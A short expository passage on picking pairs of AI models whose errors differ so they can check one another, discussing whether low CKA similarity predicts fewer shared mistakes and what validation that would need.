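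**Choosing varied models to check one another.** Models are better able to catch each other's mistakes when they make different ones. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions, but if they fail on the same questions, both are wrong on 20%. A low CKA score would help to choose a pair only if it predicted fewer shared mistakes on new tasks, among pairs of similar accuracy. It may not, because networks with very different hidden states can give identical answers. Researchers would also need to check that the same pairs look different when questions are reworded or their length changes, and that pairs chosen by CKA share fewer mistakes than pairs chosen at random. Where they can check the answers, counting shared mistakes directly is simpler. With either method, they would have to repeat the comparison after updating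 one of the models, since new training data could give both models the same weaknesses.
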